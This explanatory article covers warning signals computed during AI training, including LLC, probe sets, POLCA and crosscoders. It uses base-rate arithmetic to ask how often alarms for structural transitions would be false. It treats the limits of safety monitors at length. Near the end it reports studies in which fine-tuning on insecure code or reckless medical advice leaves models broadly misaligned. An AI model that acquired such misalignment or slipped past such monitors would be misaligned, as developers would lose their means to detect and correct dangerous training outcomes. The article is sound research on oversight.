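# False alarms and harmless transitions in warning signals taken during AI training

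## What is a training-time warning signal, and what counts as a false alarm?

A training-time warning signal is a number that researchers compute from an AI model during training, hoping that a sudden shift in it will reveal a sudden change inside the network. Some AI safety researchers want to use these signals as alarms, so that developers could stop and investigate if a model acquired a dangerous skill or an undesirable goal before the training run finished. But networks also change abruptly for harmless reasons, probably very often in large models, so if an alarm fires at every abrupt change, nearly all of its warnings of danger may be false.

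### Training, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69 nats, and if it gave 0.9, the loss is 0.11 nats. After each batch of text, the training algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (the *gradient*) and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

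During training, developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Researchers can test the model at each checkpoint or examine how it computes. They find that groups of weights come to work together as mechanisms with an identifiable function, called circuits, even though nobody designed them and training only reduces the loss.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit that appears abruptly consists of attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an *induction head* makes B a more likely prediction. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position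 after it. When A reappears, the second uses this information to find the B that followed the earlier A, and raises the probability of B. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the network has learned a small algorithm rather than a list of phrases.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models over the course of training. They measured how much a model gains from context by the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The gain was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and then stayed flat. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed none of these changes. When the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads, the gain also appeared in one-layer models and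 came earlier in deeper ones. This makes a causal link between induction heads and the gain likely in small models, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

In a paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models predicted the end of "Dursleys" better after the window, because the name had appeared earlier in the text. They did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

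A transition can involve only a small part of a network. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in a simplified model stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head.

### Why watch for abrupt changes?

*Developmental interpretability* is a research programme that tries to understand a network through the history of such changes, much as developmental biology explains an organism by its growth from an embryo. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out three practical aims: to detect when structural changes happen, to trace each one to a subset of the weights, and to place it among the structures already present. Taking a whole network apart takes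 a lot of work, and developers could use a record of changes to decide "when and where to look" with other tools. Ideally, they would prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or abort the run. Timaeus, the research organisation behind the programme, stated the same hope in *Announcing Timaeus*.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the founding post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, undersold its case. He argued in a comment that a model changes slowly and continuously between transitions, so anyone watching from outside can see where its behaviour is heading and has plenty of time to react. Abrupt changes matter most to detect because the earlier trend no longer predicts what comes next. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that if a capability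 can appear after a little more training, a clean result at an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model.

Wentworth's argument is about what an outside observer can extrapolate, and the inside of the network may be more predictable. In *grokking*, which is seen in small models, a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. The circuit responsible grows gradually during the long plateau in between. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the founding post, told another commenter that training and test performance lag behind transitions, and that measures of the network's geometry seemed to change earlier in the few cases he had seen. Researchers hope to use such early changes as warning signals, but Barez and colleagues stress that nearly all the evidence so far comes from re-examining finished runs in which researchers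 already knew what had formed.

The argument also doesn't show how often a surprise is harmful, since harmless abilities can arrive just as abruptly as harmful ones. Hoogland and colleagues wrote that their programme could fail if transitions occur almost constantly and there is no effective way to triage them. They also said that most of the important structure might form gradually, in which case an alarm for abrupt change would miss it.

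### What "phase transition" means

Olsson and colleagues called the formation of induction heads a "phase change" and tentatively compared it to melting ice. In physics, the term has an exact meaning. A system such as water settles into the state with the lowest *free energy*, a quantity that is lower when the system has less energy or more disorder. A phase transition is a point where the free energy stops being smooth as a variable such as temperature changes. In a first-order transition, such as melting, the first derivative of the free energy jumps, while in a second-order transition the first derivative is continuous but the second is not.

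Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, has a counterpart for learning. Imagine keeping a probability distribution over all possible weights and updating it by Bayes' rule as n data points come in. The probability concentrates in the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss in that region and λ its effective complexity. Compare a simple region (L₁, λ₁) with one that is more accurate and more complex (L₂ < L₁, λ₂ > λ₁). The complex region wins once n(L₁ − L₂) exceeds (λ₂ − λ₁) log n, and the distribution then shifts suddenly from one region to the other. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, took this picture as their guide to real training, while noting that the general connection remains to be understood. A real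 run follows one path through the weights and keeps no distribution over them. That most of the abrupt changes seen in training are phase transitions in this sense was, for the founders of developmental interpretability, a conjecture.

Many papers mean only that some curve is S-shaped, and an S-curve needs much less. Suppose an ability depends on two parts with strengths a and b and works in proportion to their product p = ab, with loss ½(1 − p)². If a and b start out small and equal, following the gradient gives

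dp/dt = 2p(1 − p),

the equation of the logistic curve. The ability sits near zero for a long time, climbs steeply and levels off, with no break in smoothness anywhere. Induction needs two heads, so something similar may be at work there. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) ties the sudden fall in loss in small models to the formation of induction circuits, yet many of the individual heads develop gradually and the sharp change comes from their sum, according to the summary by Barez and colleagues.

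For a warning system, it is useful to define transitions more broadly than physicists do. A *structural transition* is a comparatively abrupt change in how a network computes, whether or not its behaviour visibly changes. The term implies nothing about free energy, and a structural transition won't necessarily have the precursors that physicists know from some phase transitions.

### Three signals

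The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is λ in the formula above, evaluated around the model's current weights. A network counts as simple there if the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss, and as more complex if almost any move raises it. To estimate the LLC, researchers start a noisy random walk from a checkpoint, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), keep it close to its starting point, and record the average rise in loss, which is small when the LLC is low.

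In their 2024 study, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC of a language model with about three million weights and used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages. Heads that copy the previous token formed in the third stage, and induction heads formed in the fourth. They found no significant change in the model's structure or behaviour in the fifth. The LLC is attractive because researchers can use it without knowing in advance what is forming, but for the same reason, a change in the LLC doesn't show them what is forming. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes to show up in the LLC.

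Another approach uses a *probe set*, a fixed collection of inputs. Researchers record the loss on each input over a window of training steps and compute the covariance of those losses, which measures how they rise and fall together. While nothing new is forming, the losses mostly fluctuate independently. A new circuit that serves many inputs should make their losses move together, so that a single shared pattern comes to dominate the covariance. This method takes little compute because it needs only the model's ordinary predictions. But if none of the chosen inputs draws on the new ability, the signal can stay flat while the network changes.

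The easiest signals to collect are telemetry that a training run produces anyway, such as the loss, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) or the overall size of the weights. A big enough transition leaves a bump in the loss curve, but most transitions are too small to see there, so a smooth curve is no evidence that nothing happened. Warnings from telemetry can also come late. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point and tried to predict when each would acquire induction. The best rule based on the loss ordered the models as well as a rule based on the previous-token head did, but it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, compared with 975 for the rule based on the head.

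### From signal to alarm

A signal becomes an alarm only when somebody adds a threshold and a response. The threshold is the value, or the size of change, at which the alarm fires. The response is what people do next, such as running extra tests, pausing the run, changing the training data, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Each of these takes time and computing power, so the number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends as much on the response as on the signal. Barez and colleagues recommend setting both the acceptable range and the response to a breach in advance, and testing again after any intervention. They know of no published system that carries out this whole process at scale.

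An alarm can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table below illustrates them with invented numbers for 100 transitions, 10 of which are dangerous.

| | Dangerous transition | No dangerous transition |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 true alarms | 18 false alarms |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 72 correct silences |

Four rates follow from it.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous transitions that set off the alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
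- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that set it off, here 18 of 90, or 20%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms with a dangerous transition behind them, here 8 of 26, or about 31%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all transitions that are dangerous before anyone consults a signal, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the eight true alarms. Sensitivity matters to someone asking whether the monitor would catch a dangerous change, but an engineer whose alarm has just gone off needs to know the precision, which is the share of alarms that are true.

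Precision and the false-alarm rate depend on what is counted. The example counts only transitions, but a monitor also takes readings while nothing is changing, and an alarm at such a moment also belongs in the top right cell. It lowers precision but doesn't change the base rate. Howe counts whole runs, defining the false-alarm rate as the share of runs that raise an alarm although the capability never arrives. A 1% rate per run would be excellent, but a 1% rate per reading makes at least one false alarm practically certain over 1,000 independent readings. Howe also separates runs that would have acquired the capability with more training, because an alarm in such a run may be early rather than wrong.

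A bigger difference is what counts as success. Howe scores an alarm as correct if induction follows. If a safety monitor went off at the same moment, it would have detected a real change, but the alarm would still be false unless that change was dangerous. Good results at detecting transitions therefore don't show that a method can detect danger.

### Noise and benign transitions

Some false alarms occur when the reading crosses the threshold although the network hasn't changed. The batch of text may have been unusual, or the random walk that estimates the LLC may have drifted by chance toward higher loss. Others come from a *benign transition*, a real structural transition that creates nothing dangerous. The formation of induction heads is the obvious candidate, but calling it benign requires a judgement that can't be made from the signal alone. Olsson and colleagues noted that learning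 from context makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long text.

Better measurement reduces only the false alarms caused by noise. Write a reading as s + e, where s is the true movement of the signal and e is the measurement error, and let the alarm fire when the reading exceeds a threshold T. If nothing has happened, s is zero and only error can push the reading past T. Averaging k independent estimates shrinks the typical error by a factor of √k, so with enough estimates these alarms nearly disappear. But if a benign transition moves the signal by more than T, removing the error makes a false alarm certain rather than just likely. With perfect measurement, the false-positive rate among benign transitions equals the share of them whose true effect exceeds T, which is not necessarily small. More precise measurement may even increase false alarms if users lower T to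 detect weaker signs of danger, because smaller benign changes can then trigger the alarm too.

Howe produced this kind of failure on purpose, using induction as a stand-in for the feared capability and the previous-token head as the warning signal. In one artificial language, the head formed only when the training text contained repetition, and the alarm did not go off in any of the ten runs without it. Howe then built a second language in which knowing the previous token was useful even without induction. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the head formed anyway and the alarm went off every time. The readings were accurate, and a finer measurement of the head would have confirmed them. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required the model's behaviour to show early signs of copying at the same checkpoint.

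## How many structural transitions does a large model go through, and how many are harmless?

Nobody knows how many structural transitions a large model goes through, and the number of false alarms a developer would face depends largely on the answer. When Hoogland and colleagues founded developmental interpretability in 2023, they listed four ways the programme could fail, two of which concern the number of transitions. Transitions may be *too infrequent*, with large structures such as induction heads forming abruptly while the network acquires almost everything else gradually. They may also be *too frequent* in some part of the weights for anyone to pick out the ones that matter.

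Warning signals could both raise false alarms and miss a real danger in the same model, since thousands of harmless skills might arrive abruptly while one dangerous tendency builds up slowly. The founders' working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge emerges in transitions to make them a good way to organise the study of networks, and they made testing this an immediate priority.

### The objection that a detector would fire all the time

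In an online discussion of the programme's aims, a reader objected that understanding transitions sounded useful for alignment but detecting and locating them did not, because tools that did only that would be "firing all the time".

Daniel Murfet replied that it was too early to know how many transitions occur in the training of a large language model. If there are many, he expected them to range in scale. The formation of induction heads is at the large end, since it changes how the whole network computes. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, is at the small end. In toy models, features enter superposition through a phase transition, and Murfet thought the same was likely in larger models. Because small transitions are hard to see without more sophisticated tools, he didn't expect researchers to be overwhelmed by them.

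This reply is reassuring only while the instruments can't detect small transitions. The programme aims to build better instruments, and each improvement would reveal more of them. Developers could ignore small transitions, but that is safe only if the dangerous ones are large, and Murfet didn't claim that they are. In the same reply, he said the programme might fail because all the transitions that matter for alignment could be small and studying them could take a lot of compute. For example, a circuit that makes a model misbehave on one rare phrase might leave nearly all the model's other computation unchanged. To catch that circuit, a developer would need a monitor so sensitive that it would also detect every harmless transition of the same size.

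### Why many abrupt changes can look like smooth progress

The loss curve of a large model is mostly smooth, which might suggest that transitions are rare. A small calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, and the loss on skill i at step t is

ℓᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − τᵢ)/10)).

This is a sigmoid that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 within about 44 steps around its midpoint τᵢ, where it drops by 0.025 per step. If the midpoints are 10 steps apart, at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000, the average of the 100 curves is practically a straight line, falling by 0.001 per step except near the two ends. With only ten skills, whose midpoints are 100 steps apart, the average looks like a staircase, falling by 0.0025 per step at each midpoint and by about 0.0001 per step halfway between them. Transitions are therefore easiest to see in the loss when there are few of them.

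Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, produced the same effect in a network trained on 64 small tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among certain bits in a string was odd or even. The loss on each task dropped suddenly at a different time, and the network tended to learn common tasks before rare ones. The average loss declined smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the median task's transition.

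The average loss would also fall smoothly if the model learned every skill gradually, so a smooth loss curve can't show whether abrupt transitions occurred. To find out, researchers have to break the average into its components.

### Splitting the loss with POLCA

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) did this with a three-step method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). POLCA splits the loss by example, because different texts require different skills, and by direction of movement through the weights, because predicting a single token may take several skills.

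1. **Choose directions.** At regular intervals in training, the researchers find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions they already have. (Technically, it is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) Afterwards they discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the run, since movement there is mostly oscillation.
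2. **Divide up each change in loss.** Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the change in the loss on example x is approximately the sum, over all directions b, of (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b), plus a small correction for curvature. Adding up one direction's contributions over time gives a loss curve for that example and that direction alone.
3. **Group the examples.** For each direction, a clustering algorithm puts together examples whose curves have similar shapes and timing. Examples that improve together along the same direction probably rely on the same skill.

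Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and the weights move 0.01 along both. POLCA records a fall of 0.02 nats along the first direction and a rise of 0.01 nats along the second, while the ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.01 nats.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a model with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew which skills to look for, because each digit of an answer has a position and either does or doesn't need a 1 carried from the column to its right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves of individual tokens largely recovered the positions but not the carrying, whereas POLCA recovered both.

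| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The 35.5% is evidence that learning went on along some directions after the overall loss looked flat, but it doesn't show how sudden that learning was. The researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment, even one that bends gently. They call the breakthrough hidden if, averaged over the cluster, it comes after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. The figure also depends heavily on the directions chosen. Random ones recovered carrying almost as well but gave a tenth as many hidden breakthroughs.

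The team then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They discarded four directions, and 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases in apposition from similar-looking noun phrases, such as items in a list, and the model got better at one group as it got worse at the other. Several of these curves changed suddenly while the tokens' ordinary loss stayed smooth.

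An alarm attached to such curves would go off when a model learned harmless skills, such as carrying a digit or recognising an apposition. The experiments don't show how many transitions a model goes through, because the researchers chose the number of directions themselves. POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to small models.

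### How many transitions would theory predict?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory from which one can derive rough expectations. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, called *quanta*, each of which the model has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others. Rank them by usefulness, and let the share of predictions that need the k-th quantum be

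p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

If learning a quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount wherever that quantum is needed, then after the first n quanta the remaining reducible loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. This gives the smooth power law that developers see when they increase model size or data, even though each step is all-or-nothing. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law.

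The theory quantifies the weakness in Murfet's reply. For the Pythia models, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083. A quantum's effect on the average loss is proportional to p_k, so the number of quanta with an effect larger than s is proportional to s^(−1/(1+α)), or about s^−0.92. A monitor that could detect effects a tenth as large would therefore detect about 8.4 times as many transitions.

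In this model, the size of a transition depends on how often the skill helps predict the training text, not on whether the skill is harmful. A dangerous skill that rarely helps would rank low. If it were the 10,000th quantum, a monitor that could detect its effect on the average loss could also detect the 9,999 quanta ranked above it.

Transitions would also continue throughout training. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time needed to learn a quantum may be proportional to 1/p_k. If so, the number learned after S steps grows as S^0.92, almost in proportion to the length of the run. As a hypothetical example, if the first quantum took 100 steps, a run of 100,000 steps would include about 590, or one every 170 steps on average.

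I would not rely on the timing, however. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares the premise of discrete skills, reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The evidence from real language is also thin. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters according to how each token's loss would change the weights of a small Pythia model. Many clusters were coherent, including one for continuing a numerical sequence, but the researchers chose the number of clusters themselves. On a logarithmic plot, cluster size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

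### Counting features across checkpoints

More recent studies of larger models track *features*, which are directions in a network's internal activity that respond to a recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns. The usual tool is a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activity of several checkpoints from one shared dictionary of features. Researchers can then follow each feature's strength through training.

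Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for the model with 160 million weights and 32,768 for the model with 6.9 billion. Some features existed in the random starting weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, when most features also changed direction to one nearly perpendicular to the old one. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually.

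These figures don't mean that the model went through tens of thousands of transitions. The researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and the many features that form together around step 1,000 could count as one transition or thousands. A monitor with a single signal for the whole network might raise one alarm at that point, while one with a signal for each feature might raise an alarm for every feature that formed abruptly.

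Internal change also continues after a model stops improving on a test. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked features for subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion weights each, and saw features disappear as well as emerge. In one of the models, OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the internal activity kept changing until the last checkpoint they studied, at 3 trillion. A monitor of internal change could keep raising alarms for nearly the whole run while the tested behaviour barely changed.

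Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report even larger swings. They built a dictionary from the final checkpoint of a 12-billion-weight Pythia model and checked how many of its labelled concepts, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Warranty Types in Law", were active earlier. The share was below 3% for the first 1,000 steps. It rose by 17.5 percentage points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps, and rose by 55.9 points over the 10,000 after that. However, most checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, which is too far to distinguish a jump from a steady climb. The dictionary may also miss concepts that earlier checkpoints represent along a different direction, which is a serious possibility given the rotations that Ge and colleagues found.

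The choice of checkpoints can greatly change the result. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the matrix that converts a model's final internal state into a score for every possible next token. Using 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found that 24% of the readout's features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted the dictionary of features only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02%.

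### The case that most learning is gradual

Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping at one. That could mean most tokens depend on many quanta, but they conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Minniti and colleagues also question how far their picture extends to complex skills, which may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

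A model's performance can also improve suddenly after gradual internal changes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly learned internal features that at first did little for their performance, then abruptly mastered the whole task. A transition in the models' behaviour might therefore show up as only gradual change in their features.

Sceptics also doubt that real networks have phase transitions in the physicists' sense. In another online exchange, a reader knew of no case outside toy models that clearly met this stricter definition. A researcher in the programme agreed that nobody had yet established such transitions in larger networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist. Researchers have since found stages with the LLC, but these don't settle the question, because a boundary between stages need not be a phase transition in this sense.

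False alarms depend less on the physics of a change than on how long it takes compared with the time between readings. A change that takes 5,000 steps looks like a jump with readings every 10,000 steps, and like a gentle slope with readings every 100. If most learning is gradual, frequent readings would reduce false alarms.

### Abrupt changes that developers cause themselves

Developers also change the training process partway through, and this can move a warning signal even if the network has learned nothing new.

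The *learning rate* sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers usually raise it over a warm-up period and lower it later, sometimes in sudden steps. Because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, the weights jitter instead of settling. Near the bottom of a simple bowl-shaped loss, the jitter adds about ησ²/4 to the loss, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradient. If developers cut η to a tenth, this excess soon shrinks to a tenth too. The loss drops sharply, although the network computes in much the same way as before. An alarm triggered by this drop counts as a false alarm caused by noise, but averaging more readings won't remove it because the drop isn't random.

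A new *data mixture* can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0 nats per token on computer code and 2.5 on prose. If developers raise the share of code from 20% to 50%, the average training loss falls from 2.2 to 1.75 nats before any weight changes. *Longer contexts* also lower the average because, as Olsson and colleagues found, tokens late in a passage are easier to predict. Researchers can avoid both jumps by computing the signal on a fixed probe set, with texts of fixed length.

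In a *loss spike*, the loss rises suddenly and without warning, for instance because of an unusual batch or a numerical instability, and usually comes back down. Developers sometimes return to a checkpoint from before the spike and skip some of the data. A spike is likely to disturb the gradient norm and other telemetry too, so several signals may trigger alarms at once without any dangerous cause.

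Developers could ignore alarms around planned changes, but this would be risky when the change is a new data mixture, because new material is an obvious source of new abilities. If the mixture adds a lot of text about breaking into computers, for example, developers should watch alarms especially closely in the weeks after the switch.

A transition that coincides with a change in the training schedule isn't necessarily caused by it. He et al. found that the readout of the Pythia models reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, a window that includes the end of the learning-rate warm-up at step 1,430. They tested the connection in models with 31 million weights. Halving the warm-up didn't change the typical time at which features peaked, but raising the readout's own learning rate fourfold moved that time from step 64 to step 32. They trained only one model per setting, so these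 results are suggestive at best.

### No one has labelled the transitions

None of these studies sorts the changes it found into harmless and dangerous ones. Almost all the skills they name are ordinary, but the researchers mostly looked for grammar, arithmetic and school subjects, in models too weak to do much harm. Predicting text requires many ordinary skills, so it is reasonable to guess that nearly all transitions in a large model are harmless, but nobody has measured the share.

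To count a large model's structural transitions and estimate how many are harmless, researchers would have to define in advance what counts as one transition, save checkpoints often enough to separate neighbouring ones, and study models capable of dangerous behaviour. They would then have to work out what each transition in a random sample contributes to the model's behaviour. Whether some transitions are harmless would still be disputable, since a circuit that is harmless when it forms can later become part of something harmful.

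The sample would also have to be large. If researchers labelled 300 randomly chosen transitions and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all transitions are dangerous. A model with 10,000 transitions could still have almost 100 dangerous ones.

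## How often is an alarm right when dangerous transitions are rare?

Nobody knows what share of transitions are dangerous, but developers can assume a share and calculate how often an alarm would be right. If one transition in 10,000 is dangerous, even a very good monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one.

### Calculating precision

Call the base rate π, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f, and imagine a training run with N transitions. Of these, Nπ are dangerous, and Nπs of the dangerous ones set off the alarm. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and N(1 − π)f of those set it off too. To get the precision, divide the true alarms by all alarms. N cancels, which leaves

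precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of an alarm given danger (s) into the probability of danger given an alarm.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 transitions and exactly one is dangerous. A monitor with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false ones, so its precision is 0.99 / 100.98, or about 1%. People who hear that a test is "99% accurate" tend to expect about 99% of its alarms to be right because they overlook how rare the condition is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

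Increasing sensitivity to 100% would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would raise precision to 9%. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.99 / 9,999, or about 1 in 10,000. For nine in ten to be true, it would have to be about 1 in 91,000.

The alarm is still informative. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem becomes

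odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × s/f.

The factor s/f is the alarm's *likelihood ratio*, which is 99 here. The alarm raises the odds of a dangerous transition from 1:9,999 to 1:101, a large increase from a very low starting point.

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 99% and varies the other two numbers.

| Base rate | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 0.1% | Precision if f = 0.01% |
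|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A tenfold fall in the base rate cancels out a tenfold improvement in the false-positive rate. The figures overstate how often an alarm is right, because they leave out alarms that go off while nothing in the network is changing.

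Rarity also makes a monitor seem more informative than it is when it raises no alarm. In the example, a transition that doesn't set off the alarm has only about a 1 in 990,000 chance of being dangerous, but the chance was only 1 in 10,000 before the monitor checked it. A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of transitions correctly, compared with 99% for the one in the example.

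### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The classic statement of the problem comes from computer security, where intrusion detection systems search a network's logs for signs of an attack. Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. The base rate, meaning the share of records affected by an intrusion, is 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000.

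With these assumptions, a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the last case gives 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. He concluded that the limiting factor is a detector's ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise intrusions.

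A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published tests. Some detectors came close, but several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. All the results that Axelsson classed as anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect, missed the requirement by at least a factor of ten. An alarm that fires at any abrupt change in a neural network uses the same strategy.

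Axelsson admitted that his base rate was subjective and that he had "somewhat skirted" the question of how much data should count as one event. Both problems are worse for transitions, which have no natural unit like a log record. So although his formula applies to AI training, his target false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 does not.

Real alarm records suggest that he wasn't too pessimistic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the activity they were meant to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. These alerts resemble alarms set off by harmless transitions. When attacks are very rare, even extremely low false-positive rates are typically unacceptable in many security applications, according to Biggio's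 *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in attacks. More sensitive monitors could cause the same problem in AI training. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a monitor that can detect effects a tenth as large finds about 8.4 times as many transitions. If none of the extra transitions is dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in 84,000, and the precision in the example falls from 1% to 0.12%. The finer monitor would be worth having only if the dangerous transition might be too small for the coarser one to detect.

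### Dangerous changes are more common in some settings

Danger isn't always rare, and the same test can be useful in one population and nearly useless in another. A US scientific panel showed this for lie detectors in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), using a hypothetical test that catches half of all liars. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying. Among employees, 1 in 1,000 of whom is a serious security risk, only 0.4% of those who fail are lying. The panel calculated that the base rate affects the number of false positives per true positive far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

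In AI training, dangerous transitions are probably most common during *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material, such as code with deliberate security holes, sometimes makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

How often fine-tuning causes misalignment varies widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Compared with versions fine-tuned on secure code, 28% of the combinations of model and seed showed significant misalignment. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it with both seeds. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, partly because such advice overlaps with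 the test's questions about harm.

The base rate of dangerous transitions also depends on the mix of training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment appeared once malicious examples made up between 25% and 75% of the fine-tuning data. These figures describe whole runs, and a run can include many harmless transitions alongside a dangerous one, so the base rate per transition could be much lower. Still, a developer fine-tuning a large model on reckless medical advice has far more reason to take an alarm seriously than one pretraining a model on general text.

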